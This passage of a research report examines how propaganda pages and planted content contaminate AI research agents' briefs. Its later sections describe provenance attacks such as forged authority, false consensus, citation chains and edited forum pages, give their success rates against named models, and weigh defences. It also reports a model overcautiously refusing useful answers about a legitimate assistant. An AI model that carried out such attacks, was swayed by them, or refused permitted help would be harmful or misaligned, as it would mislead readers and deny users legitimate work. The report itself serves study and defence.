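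Suppose the paragraph persuades one reader in 200 who would otherwise have had no opinion. A brief with ten readers will most likely persuade nobody, but if agents put the same paragraph into 100,000 briefs with one reader each, it will persuade about 500 people. If half of the agents instead copy a neighbouring country's opposing version, the effects on the overall balance of opinion will roughly cancel out. Scale therefore matters most when many agents rely on the same few pages, for instance because one outlet has the most convenient layout.

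The same reader may also meet the claim many times. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times, and perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people immediately, a day, a week and a month after they first saw some statements, and found that repetition increased perceived truth at all four points. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found the same effect among people whose views the claims contradicted.

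Someone who receives a brief every week could therefore read about the province's "recovery" fifty times in a year. This repetition is a stronger reason for concern than a single brief, but the evidence for its effect comes from trivia statements and short experiments, and nobody has followed regular readers of AI reports over a year. Those readers would also see other accounts of the dispute, from newspapers, colleagues and perhaps the same agent.

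The order in which readers meet these accounts could matter. In the experiments on implied statements, an earlier claim made a conflicting one seem less true. If a reader first learns about the dispute from the outlet's paragraph, a more accurate account may seem less plausible later. A reader who saw the more accurate account first might likewise find the outlet's paragraph less plausible.

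## How format models, examples and background change what a model writes

Readers see only the agent's text, which the state outlet's page may already have changed. Context contamination happens when text in a model's context affects output it should have had no bearing on. The agent's use of "regime" after it opened the outlet's page for its headings would be an example.

Researchers have found that single words, irrelevant examples and emotional sentences can contaminate a model's output, and that slant in news articles can carry over into its answers. Nobody seems to have given a research agent a page from a propaganda outlet, asked it to copy only the layout, and measured what else changed.

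### Why a model can't simply skip the content

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), a paper on training models to separate instructions from data, explains that language models process everything in the context through the same attention mechanism, with no built-in distinction between instructions, data and auxiliary material. A model given a document only as a formatting example therefore processes its content too.

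Attention is the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one. It gives each earlier token $j$ a score $s_j$ and converts the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

In this standard design, every weight is greater than zero, so no token drops out completely, though a token's weight can be tiny. An instruction to use a page only for layout works by changing these weights and what the model does with the text in later steps. Models learn to follow such instructions in training, but they also respond to other cues. For example, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that a text's style had more effect than the tags around it on how models classified it.

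*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) tested how well models can keep a word from influencing their writing. Each of seven models was given a secret word, told not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word. A guesser model then read two stories and picked the one that matched a given word. For five of the seven models, the guesser was right 64 to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

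The instruction did help some models. For three of them, leaving it out raised the guesser's score by 20 to 27 percentage points, to nearly 100%, but for Opus it made no difference.

A stronger instruction, to avoid any theme or image associated with the secret word, made most models overcorrect. When the word was "patience", Opus described a man who hurled a plate at a wall and drove too fast. The guesser now did worse than chance on six of the seven models, because their stories had less to do with the secret word than ordinary stories would. An agent told to ignore a propaganda outlet might overcorrect in the same way and write a brief that is unfairly hostile to the government behind the outlet.

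Leakage also depended on the kind of text. Short jokes showed no leakage, and only one of the five models that wrote five-paragraph essays clearly leaked. Holtzman and West suggest that an essay's rigid structure leaves less room for a stray theme. A country brief with fixed headings is more like an essay than like a story, which is some reason to expect smaller effects in briefs.

### Irrelevant examples before a request

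In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, Abram (2026) asked models to name 20 historical or fictional figures for a dinner party. Before this request, the prompt gave five examples of an unrelated task, each asking for a number and supplying one. Abram compared nine sets of examples with a version that had none, and ran each condition 100 times on three Claude models: Haiku 4.5 (the smallest), Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The main measure was the number of guests from dark categories, such as authoritarian rulers and Nazis.

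Adding examples changed some answers regardless of what the examples contained. When nonsense words such as "blarn" replaced the numbers, Sonnet produced nonsense in about 40% of its responses and abandoned the guest list. Its lists also became darker after every set of numbers, even lucky numbers. Abram calls this structural contamination because it comes from the presence and format of the examples, not their meaning.

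The meaning of the numbers had a separate effect, which Abram calls semantic contamination. When the examples contained numbers that extremists use as codes, a few of Sonnet's lists consisted entirely of Nazi leaders. Opus's lists also became darker, but only by a quarter to a half as much, and none contained only Nazi leaders. Haiku's lists hardly changed under any condition.

In the country brief, copying the length and tense of the outlet's headline would be structural influence, and copying its verb "thwarts" would be semantic influence.

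This is one author's experiment with one task, and the examples probably had more influence than a web page would. They had the same question-and-answer format as the request, so after five nonsense answers, a model could reasonably take them as a guide and give a sixth. Earlier researchers put up to 256 examples of insecure code before requests to GPT-4o and found no harmful effect on unrelated answers. Abram suspects that GPT-4o was not capable enough to show one, but the difference in results could also come from the examples.

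### Text to continue and text to consult

The same text can affect a model very differently depending on whether the model treats it as an example to follow or a document to consult. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a Gemini model bad advice about money or extreme sports, presented either as an assistant's earlier answers or as documents. They then asked it questions, most of them on other subjects. Fewer than 1% of replies were harmful when the advice appeared in documents, and the rate was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when it appeared as earlier answers. But in one test, when the researchers asked the model to continue in the documents' style, the rate rose from zero to 68%.

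This casts some doubt on the idea that using a source for format, examples or background is safer than using it as evidence. An agent that takes a growth figure from the outlet is consulting a document, while one that imitates the style of the outlet's page is doing something closer to continuing it. Borrowing the format could therefore contaminate the rest of the brief more than citing the page as evidence would. This is an inference from experiments with harmful advice rather than propaganda, and several other models that Liu and colleagues tested showed no difference between the two presentations.

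Labelling a text as an example can also make a model much less likely to repeat the text's claims. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.5 on 500 multiple-choice questions. Before each question, they inserted a statement that a particular wrong answer was correct and varied only the label in front of that statement.

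| Label | How often GPT-5.5 chose the wrong answer in the statement |
|---|---|
| "Instruction:" | 95.6% |
| "Reference:" | 80.2% |
| No label | 72.4% |
| "Example:" | 11.4% |

Three other models also adopted the wrong answer least often after "Example:", at rates between 5.4% and 32%. The statement still had some influence under this label. Without any inserted statement, GPT-5.5 got 14.6% of the questions wrong, but those errors could fall on any of up to nine wrong options, so it would have picked the one in the statement much less often than 11.4% of the time.

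Zhu and colleagues counted how often a model repeated a claim, while Liu and colleagues looked for changes in answers to other questions. Calling the outlet's page an example might stop the agent from repeating the page's claims about the border but still encourage it to write like the outlet.

### Tone and stray associations

Contamination can change the mood of a text without adding any claim to it. In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) call this expression leakage. They had 12 small models complete phrases such as "The painting reveals", either alone or after an irrelevant sentence. Given the phrase alone, one model wrote that the painting revealed a hidden world of ancient civilisations. When the phrase followed "She received an angry phone call", the model wrote that the painting revealed a dark secret about the woman's husband.

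Köprü and colleagues counted how often an emotional sentence moved the completion towards its own sentiment. On prompts that people had written, this happened between 65% and 77% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% expected by chance. Negative sentences generally had a stronger effect than positive ones. The researchers then told six of the models to ignore irrelevant information. On the same prompts, the effect weakened in two models, strengthened in two and didn't change in two.

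These prompts exaggerate the problem somewhat, because two sentences in a row look like the start of a story, and a human writer might also connect the phone call with the painting. The equivalent in the country brief would be a section on the economy that turns out gloomier because the outlet's page was full of threats from abroad.

A model can transfer an association from one person to another. Given "He likes yellow. He works as", a model may answer "school bus driver", an effect known as semantic leakage. One explanation is that the model builds a consistent picture of the man. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this by splitting the prompt between two people, so that Henry liked koalas but the question was about Michael's favourite food. All nine models still gave answers closer in meaning to koalas than chance would predict, and four showed a stronger effect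 than when both sentences were about the same person.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues asked the models to guess the gender of someone who had walked past a place or thing with a gender stereotype, such as a cosmetics store. When the stereotype was female, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all the stereotypes, walking past had 73% of the effect of shopping there or taking part. By the same mechanism, a hostile word that the outlet applied to the neighbouring government could affect how the agent describes a third country. However, the prompts were only a sentence or two long, and a context of 250,000 tokens would contain far more text that could also influence the description.

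Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested whether an uninformative sentence before a question changes a model's answer in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*. Five models chose "he" or "she" to complete sentences such as one in which a mechanic tells a customer that the repair is finished. In some versions, an earlier sentence referred to the customer as "he" or "she", which gives no information about the mechanic. For most models, the customer's pronoun predicted the choice better than anything else the researchers measured, including gender stereotypes about the job.

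Simple repetition of the pronoun would explain much of this. But in 19 to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model, the earlier pronoun still affected the choice after Kumar and colleagues had allowed for its overall effect. Sentences with no pronoun and no connection to the subject usually had less influence. The study covers only choices between two pronouns and did not test people, who might make some of the same errors.

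Given this result, a research agent that writes fair briefs in tests where its context contains only good sources may write differently after it opens the outlet's page, even if that page has no information it needs.

### Slanted background

Background can mislead even when every statement in it is true, as the outlet's timeline did when it left out the February raid. Researchers call this informational bias, where a writer sways the reader by selecting, omitting or emphasising facts, or by adding tangential ones.

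In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, PoliFrameQA, to trace such facts from news articles into a model's answers. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds documents and a model writes an answer from them. The benchmark has 1,907 questions about US political news and 5,721 articles. Each question has three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet.

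The researchers first had GPT-4o-mini answer each question from one article at a time. Software divided these answers into about 71,400 separate facts and identified those that appeared on more than one side. For each remaining fact, an AI system judged whether including it could sway a reader, given what the other two sides had written. It labelled about 5,200 facts as biased.

People often disagree about such labels. Up to five annotators judged each of 594 facts, and their agreement was 0.46, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The automatic labels matched the annotators' combined verdicts about as well, scoring 0.45 on a similar scale. Any single label is therefore doubtful, but averages over thousands of facts are more informative unless the labels err in the same direction.

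Lai and colleagues then gave five models all three articles at once. Of the five, Llama 2 gave answers with the smallest share of biased facts, but even it repeated 55 to 60% of the biased facts from each side, compared with about 48% of the shared and neutral ones. These percentages are averages over different sets of facts, but they don't suggest that the model was filtering out bias.

The paper also concludes that models amplify some sides more than others, but its evidence for this is weaker. Four models repeated biased facts from the right more often than biased facts from the centre, but only by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. For each model, the difference could easily be due to chance.

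These results are most relevant to the border paragraph, where much of the slant would come from the choice of events. But the models were using the articles as evidence for their answers, and an agent that opened the outlet's page only for background might take less from it.

### Why attempts to remove the bias shortened the answers

Lai and colleagues tried four ways to make two of the models more neutral. Two methods added text to the prompt, either a short request for neutrality or an explanation of how left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reporting differ. The other two trained the models further, rewarding less biased answers. All four reduced the share of biased facts in the answers, but also made the answers cover fewer of the shared and neutral facts.

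| Version of Qwen2 | Shared and neutral facts covered | Biased facts as a share of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 10% |
| With a request for neutrality | 43% | 6.7% |
| After training on pairs of more and less biased answers | 21% | 2.4% |

A likely reason is that leaving things out is the easiest way to satisfy the request. To remove only the biased facts, a model would have to compare each fact with what the other articles reported. Including fewer facts of every kind avoids that comparison.

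One result that doesn't fit this explanation is that, after the training in the last row, Qwen2 repeated a slightly larger share of each side's biased facts than before (64 to 69%, compared with about 60%). This is hard to reconcile with answers that contain so much less, so the exact figures should be read with some caution. An agent told to be neutral might similarly cut the border paragraph to one sentence and still keep the one about 1974.

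### Disputed COVID-19 treatments

Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, studied how academic articles supplied as background affect models' answers. Their collection of 1,117 articles on COVID-19 included some that promoted treatments health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine. Four models answered questions with and without passages from the collection, and the researchers scored how similar the answers were to the articles, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

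When the models were given the passages, the average similarity in meaning between their answers and articles promoting disputed treatments rose from 0.80 to 0.87. Similarity to articles that emphasised research ethics stayed at 0.78. Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers had told the models to use only the passages. The score also reflects subject matter and vocabulary, so an answer that discusses hydroxychloroquine critically could score nearly as high as one that recommends it.

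*How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Salari, Amamou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested an instruction much closer to "background only". The prompt allowed GPT-4o-mini to use the ideological material to understand the question but required a neutral answer. This instruction reduced the answers' similarity to the material, most in wording and least in meaning. If the same happened in the country brief, the word "recovered" might disappear while the outlet's account of how the dispute began remained.

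However, models don't always pass on a source's slant. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models tended to move towards the political centre when they summarised news articles. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models it tested changed the framing of a text in 14.5 to 16% of their summaries, and one did so in 34.5%. Some changes were from negative to neutral and others from neutral to negative. An agent might therefore replace "recovered" with "took control of" without being told to, or introduce a slant that the outlet's page didn't have.

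### Whether larger models are more easily contaminated

The studies have conflicting results on whether contamination gets better or worse as models grow. Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Study | Models compared | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|
| Köprü and colleagues | Llama and Qwen, 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | Usually less leakage of emotional tone |
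| Holtzman and West | Llama, 3 to 70 billion, and Gemma, 4 to 27 billion | More leakage of a secret word's themes |
| Abram | Three Claude models of undisclosed size | The smallest hardly changed, and the middle one changed most |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 and 72 billion, and Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 billion | More of each side's biased facts in the answers |

Tone may behave differently from themes and facts, but that can't be the whole explanation. Köprü and colleagues also measured semantic leakage, which fell in the basic Llama models from 83% at 1 billion parameters to 69% at 8 billion. They note that an earlier study by Veronika Smilga found that smaller models generally leaked less.

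The range of model sizes may matter more, since the largest model that Köprü and colleagues tested had 8 billion parameters, and Holtzman and West found no leakage in Llama models of that size or smaller. A larger model may be better at recognising that a sentence is irrelevant, but also better at connecting it with everything else. Abram argues that Haiku is stable because it lacks the associations that would link a number to a dictator. But the Claude models may differ in training as well as size, so this is only one possible explanation.

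The studies with larger models are probably the better guide for research agents, and they suggest that switching to a bigger model won't solve the problem. In PoliFrameQA, the larger models repeated 3 to 13 percentage points more of each side's biased facts, but these facts did not consistently make up a larger share of their answers.

### The country brief with and without the outlet's page

Suppose an auditor applies the deletion test to the country brief, running the agent ten times with the state outlet's page and ten times without it. These results are invented:

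| What the auditor checks | With the page | Without the page |
|---|---|---|
| Format: sections follow the outlet's order | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Fact: growth figure from the statistics office | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fact: the army "recovered" the province in 1974 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Term: the neighbouring government is a "regime" | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Emphasis: the brief mentions the February raid | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
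| Emphasis: average share of the text about security | 31% | 22% |

The user asked for the change in section order, and the growth figure is unaffected. The sentence about 1974 almost certainly comes from the page. "Regime" is harder to attribute to the page because it also appears once without it. The agent could have picked up the word from another source or from its training data, which may have included state media. For this word, the page's contribution is therefore the difference between the two columns, about six briefs in ten.

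The auditor also needs to know how often chance alone would produce such differences. Fisher's exact test suits small counts like these. If the page had no effect, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed would be about 0.02 for "regime" and about 0.07 for the February raid. The evidence for the raid is therefore weaker, although leaving it out could mislead readers more than the word "regime" does. If the same proportions held over 20 runs of each kind, the probability for the raid would fall to about 0.004.

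The nine-point gap in the last row may mean little if the share of text about security varies between 15% and 38% among briefs written without the page.

The auditor should also choose what to check before seeing the briefs. Testing a hundred unrelated words for differences at the 0.05 significance level could turn up about five by chance. But a list made in advance will miss anything the auditor didn't think of, so it is sensible to explore one batch of briefs freely and then test any suspicions on a new batch.

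### Separating the outlet's name from its text

Deleting the page removes its headings, its text and the outlet's name all at once. To find out which of them changed the brief, a researcher could build four pages from the same template, with identical headings and sections of equal length:

| | News agency's text | State outlet's text |
|---|---|---|
| **News agency's name on the page** | A | B |
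| **State outlet's name on the page** | C | D |

The agent would get one of these pages in each run, along with the same request and the same other sources. Pages A and C have the same content, so any consistent difference between the briefs must come from the outlet's name. The agent might trust the text less under the state outlet's name, or overcorrect as Opus did with "patience". Comparing A with B would show how the outlet's text affects the brief when nothing on the page identifies its source.

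Comparing the four pages would also show whether putting the outlet's name on its text reduces the text's influence on the brief. If the outlet's text changes the brief less under the outlet's own name (C compared with D) than under the agency's (A compared with B), the agent is taking some account of who published it. If all four pages lead to briefs with the same claims, terms and emphasis, the agent has used the page only for its layout. In half of the runs, the researcher could tell the agent to use the page only for layout, and so measure how much of the contamination the instruction prevents.

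## Attacks that disguise where content comes from

In the proposed experiment with four pages, page B puts the state outlet's text under the news agency's name. Publishing such a page on the open web would be a provenance attack, an attempt to influence a system by misrepresenting who is behind content or how many independent sources support it. The outlet could also spread its account of the border dispute across several websites that seem unconnected, or have an employee pose as an ordinary user and post it in a forum.

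Provenance attacks differ from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the model in a web page. Developers can train a model to refuse such instructions, but a false name or a false second source contains no instructions to refuse and looks like evidence, which the agent is supposed to use.

Researchers have tested these attacks by adding material to simulated search results or private document collections, without putting anything false on the public web. They planted the material to serve as evidence, so their results apply only indirectly to a page that an agent opens for its layout.

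### How models weigh a source's identity

A forged name helps an attacker only if models are more likely to believe a claim because of the name attached to it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the birth date of an invented person, and asked which value was correct. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the answers changed. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users, and government agencies ranked highest overall.

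A state outlet might benefit from this ranking twice, since it belongs to a government and looks like a newspaper. This is a guess, because the government sources in the experiment were bodies such as civil registries, which are good sources for birth dates.

Repetition overturned the ranking. When two social media users each supplied a table that contradicted the government's, the models' answers moved towards the users by an average of 34 percentage points. The shift was 30 points when one user's table appeared twice, but only 6 when a single table carried both users' names. The models evidently responded more to the repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

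The name of a real outlet also strongly affects whether a model judges a source credible. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, made screenshots of news articles, changed only the newspaper's name at the top, and asked models that can read images whether the news source was credible. For the model they studied most closely, the probability of "yes" rather than "no" was over 99% with the name *The New York Times* and about 1% with the *National Enquirer*. The model's ranking of eight outlets was close to that of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources (rank correlation 0.88), so much of this preference is reasonable.

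But the outlet's name had 1.8 times as much effect as the quality of the article's sourcing, and it mattered more than the sourcing in five of the seven models tested. The probability of "yes" was about 83% for a badly sourced article under a trusted name and about 27% for a well-sourced article under a distrusted one. The outlet's web address had nearly as much effect as its name, while the author's name and authorities quoted in the text had little.

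This comparison probably makes the models look more gullible than they are, because the question was about the news source, not the article. Someone judging whether *The New York Times* is credible would also give limited weight to one badly sourced story. The result is still worrying for anyone facing an impostor site, because such a site copies the name and address that the models relied on.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found preferences of this kind in text. The researchers showed pairs of news stories, research papers and products to 12 models. The items in each pair had equivalent content but different names. Several models consistently favoured certain names, and often favoured the corresponding web addresses and social media handles when these resembled the names. The researchers warn that attackers could exploit this by imitating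 a brand.

The preferences also affect what agents choose in real searches. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They compared pairs of results in which the agent selected only one item and one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other. Agents typically selected the worse item 68% of the time if it came from a website they preferred and the better item came from one they avoided. When the websites were reversed, they selected the worse item 2% of the time. Changing only an item's label, to the name of a preferred website, made agents select it more often.

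### Forged authority, false consensus and citation chains

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces SearchGEO, a test of whether planted pages can change an agent's recommendations. Thirteen models answered 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology, once with ordinary search results and once under each of six attack conditions, for a total of 308 cases per model. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended the attacker's invented product or service.

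| Class of attack | What the agent finds | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text or misleading snippet | A page whose visible text doesn't contain the planted claim | 0.3 to 2.4% |
| Forged authority | One page that seems to come from an institution or expert | 14.2% |
| False consensus | Three pages of different kinds that seem to agree independently | 24.8% |
| Citation chain | An apparent authority, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% |

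Success rates across all six conditions ranged from 0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%. A low overall rate can be misleading because it includes the hidden-text and snippet attacks, which hardly ever worked. The overall rate against Kimi K2.6 was 7.2%, but citation chains succeeded 29.5% of the time. False consensus succeeded 73% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash.

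The test software put the planted pages at the top of the search results, so the rates measure success only after an attacker has reached that position. They also vary by subject, with citation chains succeeding in 66% of cases on consumer technology and 18% on finance. None of the questions concerned anything like a border dispute. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

An attack could fail by this measure and still change the answer. A second score, from 0 to 1, measured how far an answer moved towards the attacker's claim. In 15% of the failed citation-chain attacks (54 of 359), the answer moved by at least 0.3 from the one the same model gave to the same question without planted pages. Some of these shifts may be chance differences between two runs. Failed attacks with hidden text produced shifts this large about 2.5% of the time, which is a rough estimate of the chance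 rate, so most of the 15% is probably real. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never recommended the attacker's product, had 8 such shifts in 264 attacks.

Models also underestimated the damage. On the consumer technology questions, they gave their own successfully attacked answers an average credibility of 0.61 out of 1, while a separate AI judge that wasn't told about the attacks gave the same answers 0.30.

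The most resistant models seem to have succeeded for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged planted pages as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the other pages. The GPT models ran few searches, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these models relied on information from their training. That would help less with a dispute their training data barely covered.

### One misleading document in a research agent

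SearchGEO's agents made recommendations after a few searches. Zhu and colleagues, in the study that describes research as a series of states, tested longer reports. For each of 100 research tasks, they wrote a false conclusion and generated supporting documents attributed to invented institutions. They made these documents available to the open agents DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed the conclusion, not if it just mentioned or quoted it.

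None of the reports adopted the false conclusion when there were no planted documents, but an average of 54.7% did when there was one. The documents therefore caused the adoptions, but the zero rate without them doesn't mean the agents were otherwise accurate, because the false conclusions were often so specific that no agent would have reached them unaided. One was that a nonexistent feature of a chemistry program improved accuracy by at least 17.3%.

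Adoption depended heavily on when the documents appeared. It averaged 40.5% when they were in the first search results and 44.2% when they became available during the research. It rose to 85.5% when up to three of them appeared at the end of the last search results, just before the agent wrote its report.

Agents probably adopted fewer early claims than late ones because an agent that sees a false claim early has time to find evidence against it or drop it from its notes. WebThinker, which compresses its notes, adopted fewer early claims than DeerFlow (28% against 53%), but slightly more late ones (88% against 83%). Agents may also have been more likely to see late documents than middle ones, which appeared only if they were relevant to a later search. That could account for part of the difference between the middle and late conditions, but not the difference between early and late, because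 early and late documents were both placed directly in the results.

The style of the documents mattered more than the apparent authority of the institution in the open agents, but not in Gemini Deep Research, which the researchers tested separately:

| Planted documents | Adoption, open agents | Adoption, Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High-authority institution, research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
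| Low-authority institution, research paper | 46.2% | 8% |
| High-authority institution, social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

In the open agents, changing a paper into a post lowered adoption by 23.5 percentage points, while lowering the institution's authority reduced it by 14.8. In Gemini Deep Research, lowering the authority had the larger effect, reducing adoption by 46 points, compared with 26 for changing the paper into a post. The finding that style matters more than authority may therefore not hold for commercial agents, although the two sets of results aren't fully comparable because the researchers had to give Gemini the documents as local files instead of search results.

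An experiment with invented statistics may help explain why a paper-like style is persuasive. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source described a plausible method and sometimes added statistics. One version used impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too small for a survey of 2,400 people. These still added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. The models nearly always spotted the error when given that claim alone and asked for a statistical review. Technical jargon from the wrong field added almost nothing, so not everything that sounded scientific influenced the models.

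A sober report from the state outlet, full of tables and notes on method, might therefore be a greater risk to the country brief than the outlet's angry editorials. The report's layout is also more attractive to copy.

### Text added to pages that anyone can edit

An attacker without a website can add text to an existing page. Zhang and colleagues, who counted how often research agents retrieve user-generated content, also tested the effect of adding a short promotional text to a page that repeatedly appears in searches on a topic. Their software added text about an invented product or service to the search results of the same three open agents as they answered the same questions.

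The paper's abstract describes the added text as "cited in 38-51% of the generated reports". The detailed results show that this range is the share of reports that named the invented product, and only among runs in which the search had returned the altered page. The overall rates with one altered page per topic were:

| Share of runs in which... | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| the search returned the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
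| the report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| the report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

If *E* means that the search returned the altered page and *M* that the report mentioned the product, then

$$P(M) = P(E) \times P(M \mid E)$$

because no report mentioned the product without this exposure. For Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 gives 0.307. The conditional rate of 50.6% describes how the agent treats the text once it has it. The overall rate of 30.7% is the better guide to what a person asking one of these questions would see. SearchGEO's rates are closer to the conditional kind, since its planted pages always appeared in the first search.

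Co-STORM cited the altered page every time the search returned it, but only about half of those reports named the product. The rest listed the page as a reference without including the planted claim. The agent may have used genuine comments on the same page, so this differs somewhat from citing a page used only for layout. It still shows that a page can gain a citation because a claim appeared in search results, even when the report omits that claim.

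The added text still influenced reports when agents retrieved full pages. It made up only 0.5 to 3.9% of the words the agents retrieved in that test, but reports named the product in 30 to 53% of runs in which the altered pages were returned. In another test, with 460 questions about dietary supplements and similar compounds, Co-STORM mentioned a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old when the study appeared. Newer models may resist the attacks better. The researchers could not test the commercial agents without putting false text on the live web, which they considered unethical.

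### Whether more documents help an attacker

The results of SearchGEO and the study of misleading documents seem to conflict on whether an attacker gains from planting more pages. In SearchGEO, false-consensus attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash 39% of the time with one planted source, 55% with two and 77% with three, while extra copies of a single institutional source made almost no difference. In Zhu and colleagues' study, adoption rose only from 54.7% with one document to 61.0% with three, and was 58.3% with five.

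SearchGEO's sources were a review, a forum post and a news article, which looked like three separate confirmations. The other study's extra documents were all research papers from high-authority institutions, and they made the same claim with the same figures. Once an agent has accepted one such paper, a second may add little.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the papers did come from different institutions. The model probably matters too. SearchGEO tested the number of sources only on Gemini 3 Flash, and adoption also rose sharply in Gemini Deep Research, from 27% with one document to 54% with three. Both systems come from Google and were less likely than the open agents to accept a claim from one document, so additional documents had more room to increase adoption.

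The task may also have contributed. An invented product has to compete with real ones that other pages recommend, so extra support is useful, while there may be no pages that contradict a claim about a nonexistent software feature. These explanations remain untested because no study has varied the documents, the model and the task together. However, a rule against counting copies would do little to protect an agent that accepts a claim from a single page.

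Websites that republish the same material, like those of the pro-Russian Pravda network, can make one source look like many. Counting these copies as separate confirmations is an error, like treating three citations of an outlet's convenient layout as three judgements that the outlet is reliable.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether 12 models notice when several pages repeating a claim all depend on one weak origin. The models received sets of five pages that repeated an invented claim from a source such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29 to 96% of cases. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) did so in at most 5%.

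Two of those five models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were less careful than they looked. In a further test, every page had the same neutral wording, and only the links between pages showed whether they shared an origin. Both models accepted most of the claims with a shared origin. Their earlier caution was a response to the origin's doubtful wording rather than to the other pages' dependence on it. State outlets rarely use such wording, even when they are guessing.

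### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to tell agents to check sources. In SearchGEO, a prompt to scrutinise sources and confirm claims lowered the attack success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. A similar instruction reduced adoption of false conclusions in DeerFlow from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. SearchGEO's prompt required two or three independent sources for a claim, a requirement that a false consensus appears to meet.

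Such instructions can also make a model distrust good evidence. Pradhan and Goley gave models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for, which a real agent would not know in advance. They measured a source's influence on a scale from 0, where the model followed the other sources, to 1, where it adopted that source's estimate. The checklist helped Claude Opus 4.5 tell impossible statistics from valid ones, but it reduced the influence of both, by 0.39 for impossible statistics and 0.18 for valid ones.

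Telling a model to ignore the outlet's name has had mixed results. It reduced the name's effect by 89% in the model Liao and Cao studied, but Khan and colleagues found such prompts largely ineffective. It would also be an odd defence for the country brief, because an agent that ignored names would resist an impostor but lose its best reason for doubting the state outlet.

A model that resists attacks may also reject legitimate sources. Chen and colleagues asked models for help with add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant, with nothing planted in the search results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which no attack in the main test had fooled, treated OpenClaw or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe in 8 of 10 cases and gave a useful answer in none. GPT-5.4-mini answered all 10 properly, but when the researchers planted a false consensus, it recommended an invented add-on in all 10. In *LaunderBench*, Claude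 Sonnet 4.6 accepted only 79% of claims that independent primary records supported, compared with 92% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 96% for GPT-5.5. The same caution could hurt small or new outlets that report accurately.

Another option is to check the finished report. Zhu and colleagues had a second agent verify DeerFlow's reports claim by claim, which cut adoption to between 20 and 58%. Adoption was 15 to 62% when they combined this with the instruction to check sources, and for one model the combination did worse than either defence alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the planted documents again and take them as confirmation. The researchers measured only the false conclusions, so the number of accurate claims wrongly removed is unknown.

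Developers can also filter what the agent reads. Zhang and colleagues examined several ways of doing this:

- Blocking eight platforms for user-generated content stops attacks on those platforms. Co-STORM's average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the score is a poor measure of what a report loses without first-hand advice from ordinary people. The block would not affect a state outlet's own website.
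- Having a model screen every retrieved page for manipulation would add 33 to 61% to the number of model calls, or 7 to 11% if it screened only user-generated content. Wrong decisions would discard honest recommendations.
- Filters that look for unnatural text failed because the planted text was more fluent than what real users write. They would have removed the real comments first.
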